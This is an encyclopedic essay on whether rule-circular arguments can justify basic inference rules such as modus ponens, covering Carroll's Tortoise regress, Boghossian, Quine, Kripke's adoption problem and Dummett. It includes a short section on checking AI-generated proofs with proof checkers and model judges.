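# Rule-circular justification of inference rules and the checking of AI reasoning

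## Rules of inference and two kinds of circular argument

A rule of inference permits drawing a conclusion of a certain form from beliefs or statements of certain forms. The best-known example is modus ponens, which permits inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q", whatever sentences replace the letters. Someone who believes that today is Sunday, and that if today is Sunday then the library is shut, can conclude by modus ponens that the library is shut. Logicians usually treat modus ponens as a basic rule, one that is not justified by any simpler rule.

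An argument for a rule is rule-circular when it uses that same rule in at least one step. Since at least the 1970s, philosophers have disputed whether such an argument can justify a basic rule, because any argument for a basic rule seems to have to use it. The dispute now also matters in practice, because computer programs and AI systems check much of the reasoning that other AI systems produce, often using the same rules.

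### Validity

A rule is valid when its conclusion is true in every possible case where its premises are true, including cases that have never come up. A single possible case with true premises and a false conclusion therefore makes a rule invalid. The fallacy of affirming the consequent, which goes from "Q" and "if P, then Q" to "P", is invalid for this reason. The premises "the library is shut" and "if today is Sunday, then the library is shut" can both be true on a Wednesday that is a public holiday.

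An inference rule can also be reasonable to use without being valid. *Knowledge of Validity* (Dogramaci, 2010) gives the example of statistical inference, in which one infers "m is a G" from "m is an F" and "99.999% of Fs are Gs". Sensible people reason this way all the time and very rarely go wrong. But the rule is invalid, because Ringo Starr is a person and 99.999% of people are not Ringo Starr, yet it does not follow that Ringo Starr is not Ringo Starr.

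Conversely, a valid rule does not guarantee a true conclusion. If the library opens on Sundays, the reasoner who concluded that it was shut applied modus ponens correctly but started from a false premise.

"Every possible case" can mean two things. The first, which Dogramaci calls metaphysical validity, requires the conclusion to be true in every possible world where the premises are true. The second, logical validity, requires that no reinterpretation of the non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false, as long as "if" and "then" keep their meanings. Modus ponens is valid in both senses.

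### Following a rule, believing that it is valid, arguing for it

A five-year-old who hears "if it rains, we stay in", sees rain and goes to fetch a board game has followed modus ponens. The child has no opinion about modus ponens, and probably lacks the concept of validity needed to form one. Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, treats this kind of rule-following as a disposition: whenever a person believes P and believes "if P, then Q", they tend either to believe Q or to give up one of the first two beliefs. People often do the latter when a conclusion is unwelcome, dropping a premise while still following modus ponens. For example, a reader who finds the library open on a Sunday stops believing that it shuts on Sundays.

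Believing that modus ponens is valid is a different state of mind. It is an opinion about all inferences of a certain form, and a person who comes to hold it has usually been reasoning by the rule for years. One can also have the opinion without the disposition: a student may accept on a textbook's authority that some rule with a forbidding Latin name is valid, and never once reason by it. (Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise turns on this gap between accepting something about a rule and acting on the rule.)

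Arguing for the rule takes a further ability. Most adults, given a minute to think, will agree that modus ponens cannot lead from truths to a falsehood. Few of them could prove it, but that alone does not show that their belief lacks justification. Boghossian distinguishes having a justification from giving one, and his question is about having one. He also reserves "justification" for the warrant that a belief can have, and uses "entitlement" for the warrant for using a rule. The child with the board game may well be entitled to reason as children do. It is harder to say what could justify an adult's belief that every modus ponens inference preserves truth, and the natural place to look is an argument.

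### The truth-table argument

Introductory logic courses explain "if" with a truth table, which lists the four combinations of truth and falsity for P and Q and gives the truth value of "if P, then Q" for each.

| P | Q | if P, then Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The argument for modus ponens then runs as follows.

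1. Suppose that P is true and that "if P, then Q" is true.
2. By the truth table, if P is true and "if P, then Q" is true, then Q is true.
3. So Q is true. **(This step uses modus ponens.)**
4. So, dropping the supposition: if P is true and "if P, then Q" is true, then Q is true.
5. Nothing in lines 1 to 4 depended on which sentences P and Q were. So modus ponens is valid.

Let A stand for everything line 1 supposes, and B for "Q is true". Line 1 supplies A, line 2 supplies "if A, then B", and line 3 draws B from them. Achille Varzi, reviewing a collection of Susan Haack's papers on logic, sets out the core of the argument in much this form and remarks that it is itself an instance of modus ponens.

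Rewording the argument does not remove its use of modus ponens. Suppose we cross out the rows of the truth table where P is false and the row where "if P, then Q" is false, leaving one row, in which Q is true. We still need modus ponens to go from "if a row survives the crossing out, Q is true in it" and "this row survives" to "Q is true in this row". An argument by contradiction needs it too. Suppose Q is false. By the table, if P is true and Q is false, then "if P, then Q" is false. Since P is true and Q is false, we conclude by modus ponens that "if P, then Q" is false, which contradicts line 1.

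### Premise-circular and rule-circular arguments

Compare a much shorter argument, which Dogramaci gives as a specimen of a bad one:

- Premise: Reasoning by modus ponens is valid.
- Conclusion: Reasoning by modus ponens is valid.

This argument is premise-circular because its conclusion is among its premises. Someone with no reason to believe the conclusion can't get one from this argument, since they would need that same reason to accept the premise. The same kind of argument could "prove" any claim, including that modus ponens is invalid or that the moon is hollow.

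The truth-table argument does not have this form. Its premise is about the meaning of "if", and the claim that modus ponens is valid first appears in the conclusion, at line 5. The argument is rule-circular because of how the reasoner gets from line 2 to line 3. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Richard Braithwaite drew the distinction between the two kinds of circularity in 1953, in work on whether past success can show that inductive reasoning is reliable. Boghossian calls premise-circular arguments "grossly circular", and Shieh (1996), in *Logical Knowledge*, contrasts "direct" with "pragmatic" circularity.

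Whether an argument is rule-circular does not depend on how good its premises are. Another of Dogramaci's examples has the premises "Mom says that reasoning by modus ponens is valid" and "if Mom says that reasoning by modus ponens is valid, then it is", and uses modus ponens to conclude that reasoning by modus ponens is valid. The argument would be useless for teaching logic, because few mothers have said whether modus ponens is valid and their word would not settle it. But we can still ask whether someone who had good reason to believe both premises would gain a justification for the conclusion, or whether using the rule would prevent that.

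Boghossian thinks it is far from obvious that an argument relies on its rule in the way it relies on its premises. People ordinarily gain knowledge by inference without first establishing that their rules are valid. If they had to, the child could never learn from the rain that it was time for a board game. Shieh gives the contrast between rules and premises less weight, because both kinds of circular argument treat the conclusion as though it were not in question. A premise-circular argument assumes the conclusion, and a rule-circular argument proceeds as if it were true. Both philosophers can agree that someone who doubts modus ponens will stop at line 3, and that repeating the rule will not help.

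### The dilemma

Many rules can be justified without a circular argument. Shieh cites the logician Benson Mates, whose textbook justifies a rule for reasoning from "something is F" by showing how to get the same results with more basic rules. The new rule is therefore safe if the basic ones are. Logicians justify most rules this way, but the basic rules still need to be justified.

An argument for a basic rule must itself use rules. If it uses the basic rule, or a rule that depends on it, the argument is rule-circular. If its rules rest entirely on other basic rules, those need arguments too, and if the stock of rules is finite, one of these arguments will eventually use a rule that an earlier argument was meant to justify. Boghossian simplifies by imagining a system in which modus ponens is the only rule not derived from another. Every argument for modus ponens must then use either modus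 ponens or a rule whose justification depends on it.

Some philosophers have held that the belief that modus ponens is valid can be justified without deductive argument, by rational intuition. Boghossian objects that no one has explained what this faculty is or how it provides knowledge. He also objects to justifying the belief on the grounds that a counterexample is inconceivable. When people say they cannot conceive of a married bachelor, they have usually used logic to reason that a bachelor is an unmarried man and is therefore unmarried.

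The past success of modus ponens is evidence for it, but that evidence is too weak to justify how sure people are of the rule. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians had only inductive evidence for it, and as Dogramaci observes, that evidence did not justify the confidence they have now. Most people are at least as sure of modus ponens as they are of any proved theorem. Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that deduction faces problems analogous to the well-known ones about justifying induction, so we can't assume that deduction is the more secure of the two.

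W. V. Quine gave experience a larger role, treating logic as part of a whole theory of the world. On his account, logic is supported when that theory, logic included, predicts observations better than its rivals. Boghossian replies that comparing the theories itself requires reasoning. Someone has to reason, for instance, that the best set of observation sentences is the one with a certain property, that this set has the property, and that this set is therefore the best. Such reasoning assumes core principles of logic. A ban on rule-circular justification would therefore rule out Quine's empirical account as well as the a priori ones.

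The remaining option is to admit that nothing justifies belief in the basic rules. Under Boghossian's linking principle, a person can be entitled to reason by a logical rule only if the belief that the rule preserves truth can be justified. If nothing could justify the belief that modus ponens is valid, then on this principle no one is entitled to use modus ponens, and every conclusion reached by using it loses its support. The sceptical conclusion loses its support too, because the sceptic reached it by deduction.

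This result makes the sceptical conclusion uncomfortable to accept, but it does not vindicate the truth-table argument, because it does not show which step towards that conclusion was mistaken. The mistake could be the ban on rule-circular arguments, or it could be the linking principle. Shieh describes a position on which the basic rules are part of what deductive justification is, much as the queen's moves are part of what chess is. A chess player needs no proof that the queen moves correctly. On this view, people may go on using modus ponens even though no argument supports it, but they do not, in the ordinary sense, know that it is valid. Shieh also asks whether anyone could then still criticise a deductive practice, or only accept it.

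### Checking the reasoning of machines

AI systems now produce more reasoning than people can check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by its models, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to company figures that Benjamin Friedman repeats in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, warn that human attention cannot keep up with output on this scale. Programs can do part of the checking. A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects fully formal proofs, and its kernel is the small core that applies the rules. About 45% of the OpenAI papers came with code for Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports. Three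 of the papers without Lean code have already been retracted over a sign error. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones by modus ponens. A program that checks such proofs has to apply modus ponens itself, which links proof checking quite directly to the philosophers' puzzle.

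Most reasoning is not in a formal language, and its evaluator is often a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a powerful model receives judging instructions as its prompt, together with the text to assess. Its verdict may be a score, a ranking or a written explanation, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists reasoning processes among what such judges assess. A model judge has no kernel that a person could read through. Its habits of inference come from training, and it may share both good and bad ones with the model it grades. When such a judge approves a step from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q", it follows the same rule as the reasoner, and it might approve a fallacy in the same way. The question about line 3 therefore applies to evaluators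 too. Is a check worth anything when the checker follows the same rules as the reasoner?

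## Carroll's regress: why a rule cannot be replaced by a premise

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short comic dialogue published in *Mind* in 1895, explains why a rule of inference cannot be replaced by a premise. If it could, arguments would contain only statements and be easier to check. Anyone who relied on modus ponens could write the rule down as another premise, and a checker could inspect it along with the others. Pavese (2021), in *Reasoning and Presuppositions*, finds this hope in the logician Gottlob Frege, who wanted mathematicians to state openly every proposition they use without proof.

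### The dialogue

Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise offers him another racecourse, one that most people think they can finish in two or three steps although it has infinitely many. It picks two statements from the first proposition in Euclid's geometry, together with the conclusion that follows from them:

- **A.** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
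- **B.** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z.** The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise points out that a reader could fail to accept Z in two ways. One reader might grant that Z follows from A and B but doubt A or B. Another might accept A and B but not the hypothetical "if A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second kind of reader and use logic to force it to accept Z.

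Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the hypothetical. The Tortoise agrees, provided that he writes it in his notebook as C. It then remarks that someone might accept A, B and C and still not see that Z follows from them. So Achilles needs another hypothetical, which meets the same objection, and so on.

| The Tortoise accepts | Achilles then asks it to accept |
|---|---|
| A, B | **C.** If A and B are true, Z must be true. |
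| A, B, C | **D.** If A, B and C are true, Z must be true. |
| A, B, C, D | **E.** If A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. |

Achilles protests that Logic would force the Tortoise to accept Z. The Tortoise replies that anything Logic is good enough to tell it is worth writing down, so Achilles writes E in his notebook. When the narrator returns some months later, they have written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

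The Tortoise accepts every premise Achilles offers but never infers Z from them. C is the premise that if A and B are true, Z must be true, and getting from A, B and C to Z takes a step of modus ponens. D is the claim that this step is valid, but using D to reach Z takes another modus ponens step, from a longer list of premises. The same is true of every further premise Achilles adds, so he can never get the Tortoise to Z by adding premises.

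Nobody replied to the dialogue in print during Carroll's lifetime. Abeles and Moktefi write in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles: Introduction* that more than 120 years of discussion have produced no accepted resolution, and that many scholars doubt Carroll had one definite purpose in writing the dialogue.

### The regress as an argument

Without the characters, the puzzle runs roughly like this.

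1. To infer a conclusion from some premises, a person must first accept, as a further premise, that those premises support the conclusion.
2. The person now has a larger set of premises, and has to infer the conclusion from that set.
3. By line 1, they must first accept yet another premise, that the larger set supports the conclusion.
4. The same holds for every larger set, so the person must accept infinitely many premises before inferring anything.
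5. Nobody can do that, so nobody ever infers anything.

People do infer things, so philosophers usually reject line 1. They disagree about what is wrong with it, because it combines several claims. Pavese separates four: that a person who infers must *take* the premises to support the conclusion, that this taking is a step in the process of inferring, that the taking is a belief or something like one, and that it works as an extra premise.

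There is good reason to think that a person who draws an inference must, in some sense, take the premises to support the conclusion. Suppose that someone who has never heard of Fermat's Last Theorem goes straight from "x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers, and n is greater than 2" to "xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ". The premise guarantees the conclusion, but this person wasn't justified in drawing it. A natural explanation is that they had no grounds for taking the premise to support the conclusion. By contrast, if a depressed person's happy thoughts always bring on unhappy ones, nobody would criticise that person for reasoning badly, because a train of associations isn't reasoning.

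Some philosophers nevertheless think that inference can be "blind", meaning that a person can infer without any view about whether the premises support the conclusion. Pavese lists Rosa, Dogramaci and Crispin Wright among them. The five-year-old who sees rain and fetches a board game looks like an example. Pavese objects that blind inference doesn't explain why we can fault the Fermat guesser but not the depressed person. Boghossian and John Broome have proposed that inferring does require taking the premises to support the conclusion, but that this taking is a disposition to follow a rule. Pavese answers that the depressed person also has such a disposition, to move from happy thoughts to unhappy ones. Others deny that inferring is a process, and hold that to infer something is just to believe it in virtue of believing that the premises support it. That may suit quick inferences, but someone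 working through a long proof is surely doing something step by step, and the regress comes back for each step.

Pavese proposes that the taking is a belief but not a premise. She compares it to the slope of the chute in a machine that dispenses balls. The slope helps to explain how fast a ball comes out, but it is not a second ball. Part of her evidence comes from the word "therefore". A speaker who says "Mary is English; therefore, she is brave" takes it for granted that being brave follows from being English, without asserting it. On this account, whenever Achilles takes something for granted, the Tortoise has him write it down as a premise. This creates a new argument, in which Achilles takes something new for granted.

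This regress is different from one about justification, though the two are easy to confuse. The regress about justification starts when we ask what justifies a person in taking A and B to support Z. If every answer had to come from a further inference, the answers would never end. Pavese notes that a philosopher can stop the regress about justification by allowing that some of these beliefs are justified without inference. This would not help Achilles, because the Tortoise never asks him to justify C or D and accepts both on request.

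### Three conclusions philosophers have drawn

The best-known moral is that rules and premises are different kinds of thing. *Rules and Self-Citation* (Simchen 2023) quotes Gilbert Ryle's 1946 version: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." For Ryle, to have a rule is to know how to do something, in this case how to reason, and a written statement of the rule comes afterwards. The Tortoise accepts every rule as a true statement but never reasons by any of them.

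Simchen is not satisfied with this. He notices that C is about A and B, and D is about A, B and C, but no entry in the notebook is ever about itself. Suppose that Achilles had written this instead:

- **C\*.** Z follows from A, B and C\*.

A Tortoise that accepts A, B and C\* can't doubt whether Z follows from them, because C\* is the claim that it does. So there is no further premise D to ask for. (The self-reference is risky. If Achilles phrases C\* as an "if" sentence, a sentence of the same form lets him prove that the moon is made of green cheese, by Curry's paradox. Simchen avoids this by using two sentences that refer to each other.) The Tortoise could reply, in Ryle's spirit, that it accepts C\* as true but not as a guide. Simchen thinks this reply has no force, since to accept that a licence covers what one is doing is already to treat it as licensed. He prefers to see a rule as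 a representation of behaviour, like a diagram of a machine. Engineers use the diagram to predict or explain what the machine does, but the machine runs without a copy of the diagram inside it.

C\* stops the list of premises from growing, but even a premise this clever leaves the Tortoise to infer Z itself. The Tortoise must now admit that Z follows from things it accepts, but it can admit this and still not accept Z. Simchen grants this, though he regards it as a fact about the Tortoise's psychology that doesn't threaten anyone else's reasoning.

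On a narrower reading, the regress tests theories of what it is to know a rule. Besson (2019), in *Knowledge of Logical Generality and the Possibility of Deductive Reasoning*, uses "cognitivism" for the view that knowing modus ponens means having explicit knowledge, such as a conscious belief, that it is valid. If a reasoner has to add that belief to the premises before using it, the regress starts, and many philosophers have given up cognitivism for this reason. On this reading, the regress does not threaten a theory on which inferring doesn't require such a belief.

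Crawford, in *Carroll's Regress and Strict Monism*, goes much further and reads Carroll as a sceptic about logical consequence. On this reading, the Tortoise asks what makes Z follow from A and B, and Achilles can only offer an endless list. Carroll concludes, according to Crawford, that nobody can explain logical consequence and that the notion is therefore incoherent. This looks self-defeating, because the "therefore" in that conclusion relies on logical consequence. Crawford responds by extending the doubt to the idea that words have different meanings at all, which leaves Carroll close to Michael Della Rocca's "strict monism".

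That is a lot to give up because one kind of explanation failed. Achilles only offers more premises, so his failure doesn't rule out other explanations of why Z follows, such as one that starts from what "equal" means. The Tortoise also grants that Z follows when it accepts C, D and E.

### Logic by convention

Some forty years after Carroll, Quine used a similar regress against the logical empiricists' popular view that the truths of logic and mathematics are true by convention, much as a new technical term means whatever the mathematicians who introduce it decide. *Quine's Master Argument* (Fox, 2010) reconstructs Quine's objection. A definition only lets people restate a truth in other words, so some truths must come from elsewhere, and conventionalists have to stipulate the basic truths of logic outright. Because there are infinitely many logical truths, nobody can stipulate them one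 at a time, so the conventions have to be general.

Speaks (2007), in *Quine's critique of linguistic theories of the a priori*, works through the convention for "if", which is roughly to let "q" be true whenever "p" and "if p then q" are true. Suppose that "it is raining" and "if it is raining, we stay in" are both true. To get "we stay in" from the convention, someone has to reason that the convention covers every pair of sentences of this form, that these two sentences are such a pair, and that "we stay in" is therefore true. This reasoning already uses modus ponens, the rule that the convention was meant to set up. A further convention about how to apply conventions would also have to be applied.

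Fox separates two difficulties that Quine conflated: applying the convention requires inference, and stating it requires words such as "every" and "if", which, according to the conventionalist, have no meaning until the conventions supply one. Quine later made the same complaint about explaining "not", "and" and "some" by giving the conditions under which sentences containing them are true, and Fox turns it into a dilemma for truth tables. Someone who does not understand "or" can't follow the truth-table explanation of it, and someone who does understand it doesn't need the explanation. Similarly, the truth-table argument for modus ponens can't teach "if" to someone who doesn't understand it, because the argument's second line contains an "if".

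Quine saw that a conventionalist could avoid the regress by saying that people can follow a convention in their behaviour before anyone puts it into words, so nobody has to infer anything from a statement of it. But he found such behaviour hard to distinguish from behaviour that involves no convention.

### Can anyone adopt a rule?

In 1974 Saul Kripke turned a related argument against Quine himself, who by then held that people could revise logic in light of experience. To revise logic this way, people would have to adopt a new rule because they had accepted a statement of it. Kripke asked whether anyone could adopt the most basic rules like that.

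His example uses universal instantiation, the rule that takes "everything is F" to "this is F". A man who never reasons by this rule might accept that all ravens are black, but he would not conclude from it that the raven in front of him is black. If we told him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and he believed us, he would only have accepted another universal statement. To apply it to the statement about ravens, he would have to go from "every universal statement" to "this universal statement", and he never takes steps of that kind. Romina Padro, who named this the adoption problem, presents it as a dilemma in a passage Besson quotes. People who already infer in accordance with a basic rule don't need to adopt it, and people who don't infer in accordance with it can't adopt it.

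Kripke's man has a different problem from the Tortoise. Achilles gives the Tortoise statements about one particular argument, whereas Kripke's man has a general rule and can't apply it to a particular case. Boghossian raised a similar difficulty for the idea that rational insight into modus ponens justifies our use of it. Insight into the general rule would justify a particular inference only if the thinker could use modus ponens to reason from "all inferences of this form are valid" and "this inference has that form" to "this inference is valid."

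Besson thinks that Padro and Boghossian both reverse the order of reasoning when they describe people as starting from a general rule and applying it to particular cases. In her view, it can strike someone that if everything is extended in space, then this atom is extended in space, and they draw the conclusion with no rule in mind. After enough cases like this, they may generalise. She also denies that matching a case to a general pattern is an inference, because we can see that "Brutus killed Caesar" and "Oswald killed Kennedy" have the same structure without deducing it from anything.

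This is a plausible account of how people acquire their rules, but it does not help Kripke's man. It has never occurred to him that the raven in front of him must be black. Even if he sees that the inference about ravens fits the pattern we described, he still has to draw the conclusion. Besson's explanation of why most of us never needed to adopt universal instantiation is compatible with Kripke's claim that nobody could adopt it.

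The fullest recent treatment is Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*. They argue that Kripke's original argument, as commentators have understood it, rests on two assumptions that his opponents can reject. The first is that a person must have the habit of instantiating before a statement of the rule can guide them. An opponent can reply that the person may acquire the habit in accepting the statement, and then use it both to apply the rule and to reason about ravens. The second is that a person can follow a rule only by inferring from it what to do. A tennis player who decides to come to the net on first serves and stay back on second serves can follow that policy without deducing anything during a point. If following a rule always took an inference, and every inference consisted in following a rule, each inference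 would require another one before it, and nobody could finish one.

Boghossian and Wright then offer a version of the problem that needs neither assumption, using Padro's example of a man called Harry. Harry has some grasp of "all". He can look at a tray and report correctly that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but he never goes from "all Fs are G" to a conclusion about a particular F. Suppose we give him the rule that, for *any* F and G, if you have the premise that all Fs are G, you may infer that this, if F, is G. Harry has to understand the word "any", and he can only understand it in his own way, which does not include going from a general claim to a particular case. Hearing the rule might cause him to gain a new understanding, but its meaning can't guide him to it.

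Harry's grasp of "all" may already commit him to the rule without his noticing. He would then be like someone who realises for the first time that if one town is downstream of a second, and the second is downstream of a third, the first must be downstream of the third. He would be discovering a commitment, which Boghossian and Wright do not count as freely adopting a new rule. They think the same dilemma arises for every logical word that a language cannot define in simpler terms, since any statement of the rules for such a word has to use the word or an equivalent.

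Giving up a basic rule is also difficult. Suppose Harry, now reasoning normally, comes to believe that if he drops modus ponens altogether, his scientific theory will run into less trouble. To drop the rule for this reason, he has to reason from the "if" to what he should do, which is modus ponens again. He might instead restrict the rule to premises that meet some extra condition. But the restricted rule is still a general conditional, so he must instantiate and detach to apply it. Boghossian and Wright add in a footnote that any adequate logic of proof-checking will have to include versions of both universal instantiation and modus ponens.

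### Dynamics

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Created Already In Motion*, draws a lesson from Carroll for minds in general, including ones that people might build. Besides a pool of beliefs, a mind needs what he calls a dynamic, a process that happens inside it. For modus ponens, the dynamic is that whenever the pool contains X and "if X, then Y", the mind adds Y. A rock has no such dynamic, so it would never arrive at Y, even if someone kept giving it X, "if X, then Y" and all of the Tortoise's hypotheticals. No argument could make the rock start reasoning, which is why Yudkowsky says a mind has to be "created already in motion".

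He extends the point from belief to action with an invented word, "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle. It won't act on that belief unless it also has a dynamic that sends whatever it labels "fuzzle" to the system that controls its movements. Adding the belief that it is fuzzle to act on fuzzle things makes no difference. A proof that minds with the right dynamic are better also makes no difference, unless the mind already has a dynamic for rewriting itself in response to such proofs.

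One commenter tried to restart the regress by suggesting that the mind would need a second dynamic that tells it to run the first. The reply in the comments was that a dynamic acts and does not state anything. That seems right, and it is close to Ryle's view of rules. A program that applies modus ponens to whatever is in its memory needs no stored sentence instructing it to do so, and adding that sentence to a program that doesn't apply modus ponens will not make it start.

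The regress shows that anyone who reasons must at some point go from premises to a conclusion without first arguing for the rule, because arguing for it would also mean drawing a conclusion. This holds for bad rules as well as good ones. A mind that affirms the consequent would conclude from a shut library that today is Sunday, and the regress would not stop it. As another commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected, having to start somewhere does not mean that you are starting in the right place. Boghossian and Wright argue that nobody could coherently give up modus ponens and universal instantiation wholesale, but they add that this leaves open how we know, if we do know, that the two rules are sound.

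## Dummett's distinction between persuading a doubter and explaining a rule

The British philosopher Michael Dummett (1925–2011) thought that a rule-circular argument can't persuade someone who doubts the rule, but may explain why the rule works to someone who already trusts it. He took this view in a 1973 essay, "The Justification of Deduction", and developed it further in *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991), based on lectures he gave at Harvard in 1976.

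### Two uses for the same argument

According to Dummett, most philosophers believe that any justification of a logical law will use that law and so be useless. They then add that logic never needed a justification. He compares them to the fox who called the grapes sour when he couldn't reach them.

Dummett first asks how far the circularity extends. The logician Dag Prawitz had illustrated it with the step from "not everything is F" to "something is not F". To check this rule in the usual way, we take any collection in which not everything is F and ask whether something in it is not F, which is the question we started with. But a teacher can argue for some laws without using them. For example, one law of classical logic implies that in any pub with people in it, there is someone who drinks if anyone there drinks. Beginners tend to find this absurd, but the teacher can argue for it by cases.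 If somebody in the pub drinks, that person fits the description. If nobody does, everyone there fits it, because classical logic counts an "if" sentence with a false first part as true. This argument uses only simpler laws, though a logician could have derived the law from them directly, without mentioning truth. For the most elementary rules, such as modus ponens, Dummett concedes that the charge of circularity is very plausible.

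Dummett therefore asks what harm the circularity does. Like Boghossian after him, he calls premise-circular arguments grossly circular. He calls rule-circularity "pragmatic" circularity because the circle lies in what the reasoner does, not in what the premises state. If the argument is meant to persuade someone who really doubts the rule, it fails, since that person will reject the step that uses the rule. If it is meant to explain why the rule holds, pragmatic circularity "need do it no harm at all".

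His reason is that people usually know the conclusion of an explanation in advance. We knew that ice floats before any physicist derived it from the densities of ice and water. The derivation explains why ice floats, and its success in explaining this may be our best reason for believing its premises. Similarly, a student who wonders why modus ponens never takes her from true premises to a false conclusion can follow a proof that contains a modus ponens step, because she has always used the rule and didn't need the proof to start.

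Gross circularity ruins explanation as well as persuasion. A derivation of a conclusion from premises that include it is bound to succeed, so its success, Dummett writes, "neither proves anything nor explains anything". His defence of pragmatic circularity therefore depends on whether a rule-circular argument can fail.

### What the explanation consists of

Deductive arguments start and end with ordinary statements. You can find out that the library is shut by trying the door, or infer it from the day of the week. The meaning of "the library is shut" seems to have been settled by direct checks like trying the door. Why, then, should we trust the inference to give the same answer as the check?

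Dummett sees two possible answers. One is that our words, including logical words such as "if", have meanings that we can describe first, and our rules of inference are justified because they are faithful to those meanings. The other is that the rules help create the meanings, so they have no justification because there is nothing independent for them to be faithful to.

On the first answer, an explanation of a rule consists of a theory of meaning and a soundness proof. The theory states what the logical words contribute to the truth of sentences containing them. The proof then shows that, given those meanings, the rule leads from true premises only to true conclusions. The truth-table argument for modus ponens is a very short soundness proof.

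The theory of meaning is by far the larger part. Hinzen (1997) explains in *Ways from Meaning to Metaphysics* that Dummett wants it to cover what speakers know when they use a language. Someone who had only a list of the conditions under which each sentence of a foreign language is true would still not know how to assert, ask or command anything in it. A philosopher can't pick whatever account of "if" makes the proof work, because the account has to fit into a theory of the whole language. Nobody has yet produced such a theory for a natural language.

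A soundness proof usually concerns a formal system, so someone must also show that the system matches the way people reason. Gullberg and Lindström (2007), in *Semantics and the Justification of Deductive Inference*, therefore divide the work into stages. A philosopher must first say what people informally mean by a valid inference, represent their practice by formal rules, and represent informal validity by a precise mathematical notion. A mathematician can prove that the formal rules are sound only after these stages are complete. A mistake in the philosophical stages could leave us with a correct proof about the wrong rules or the wrong notion of validity.

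Sometimes an argument can close this gap. Gullberg and Lindström describe the logician Georg Kreisel's argument about first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "if", "not", "all" and "some". If a sentence is valid in the informal sense, it is true in every mathematical model. If it is true in every model, Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that the formal rules prove it. And if the rules prove it, it is valid in the informal sense, because the rules are intuitively sound. So informal validity, truth in every model and provability all apply to the same sentences. The last step assumes that the rules are sound, so the argument would not persuade anyone who doubted them, but it can still reassure people who trust them that the mathematicians' notion of validity matches their own.

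### How a rule-circular proof can fail

Suppose we explain "if" by saying that "if P, then Q" is true exactly when, if P is true, then Q is true. The explanation uses the word it is meant to explain. Anyone who reasons by modus ponens can use this explanation to prove that modus ponens is valid, and someone with different rules for "if" could prove those valid in the same way. Dummett calls such explanations programmatic, and he agrees that proofs based on them are worthless because they are bound to succeed.

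The four-row truth table for "if" is more informative. If we changed its second row so that "if P, then Q" counted as true when P is true and Q is false, the argument for modus ponens would fail at line 2, however firmly we relied on modus ponens while reading the table. Gullberg and Lindström give a seven-line proof of modus ponens in which one line says that if "if A, then B" is true, then if A is true, B is true. Taken alone, that line only repeats the programmatic explanation. It helps to explain something only because the reader can derive it from the table.

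Dummett's example of a proof that can fail uses Beth trees, which the logician Evert Beth devised for intuitionistic logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett* explains that intuitionists consider a mathematical statement true only if there is a proof of it. Since there may be no proof of a statement or its negation, they don't accept the law of excluded middle, which says that "A or not A" is true for every statement A.

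A Beth tree maps the ways an inquiry might go. Each point is a state of information, and the branches from it are ways of learning more. "Not A" holds at a point if A holds neither there nor at any later point. "A or B" holds at a point if every path through it includes a point where A holds or a point where B holds.

Suppose mathematicians are looking for a proof of A. Each year they may find one or keep looking. On the path where they never find one, A never holds. "Not A" never holds there either, because at every point they might still find a proof the following year. So "A or not A" does not hold at the start of the search, and excluded middle is not valid on this theory of meaning. Even if we use excluded middle to describe the tree, for instance by saying that a given path either reaches a proof or does not, we can't show that the law is valid.

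Modus ponens can be proved valid on a Beth tree. There, "if A, then B" holds at a point if, at that point and every later one, B holds wherever A does. Suppose that A and "if A, then B" both hold at some point. Since the definition covers that point itself, B holds there too. This proof uses modus ponens, but it could have failed under a different definition. Suppose "if A, then B" were defined to hold at a point when B holds wherever A does at *later* points. The last point of a finished inquiry has no later points, so "if A, then B" would hold there automatically, even if A held and B did not. Modus ponens would then be invalid, and we would have used modus ponens to show this.

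This also means that people who set out to explain their own logic may end up revising it. Dummett did not think classical logic could be explained as it stands, and he came to favour intuitionistic logic. Gullberg and Lindström make the general point that someone who takes the philosophical arguments seriously could be forced to give up rules they had hoped to justify.

### Explaining too much

Dummett thinks that most philosophers who try to justify deduction justify it too strongly. They say that a person who recognises the premises of a valid argument as true thereby recognises the conclusion as true. If that were right, mathematicians would know every theorem as soon as they accepted the axioms.

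Pinto (2001), in an article also called *The Justification of Deduction*, quotes a passage from the 1973 essay that already contains the puzzle. Deduction is legitimate only if recognising the premises as true has already done whatever is needed for recognising the conclusion as true, but it is useful only if people can recognise the premises as true without having recognised that the conclusion is.

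One of Dummett's favourite examples is Euler's proof about the bridges of Königsberg, which shows that anyone who crosses all seven on a single journey must cross at least one of them twice. An observer could follow a walker and tick off all seven bridges without noticing the repeated crossing, even though it was there to be seen. Euler's proof shows how to reorganise the same observations to reveal it.

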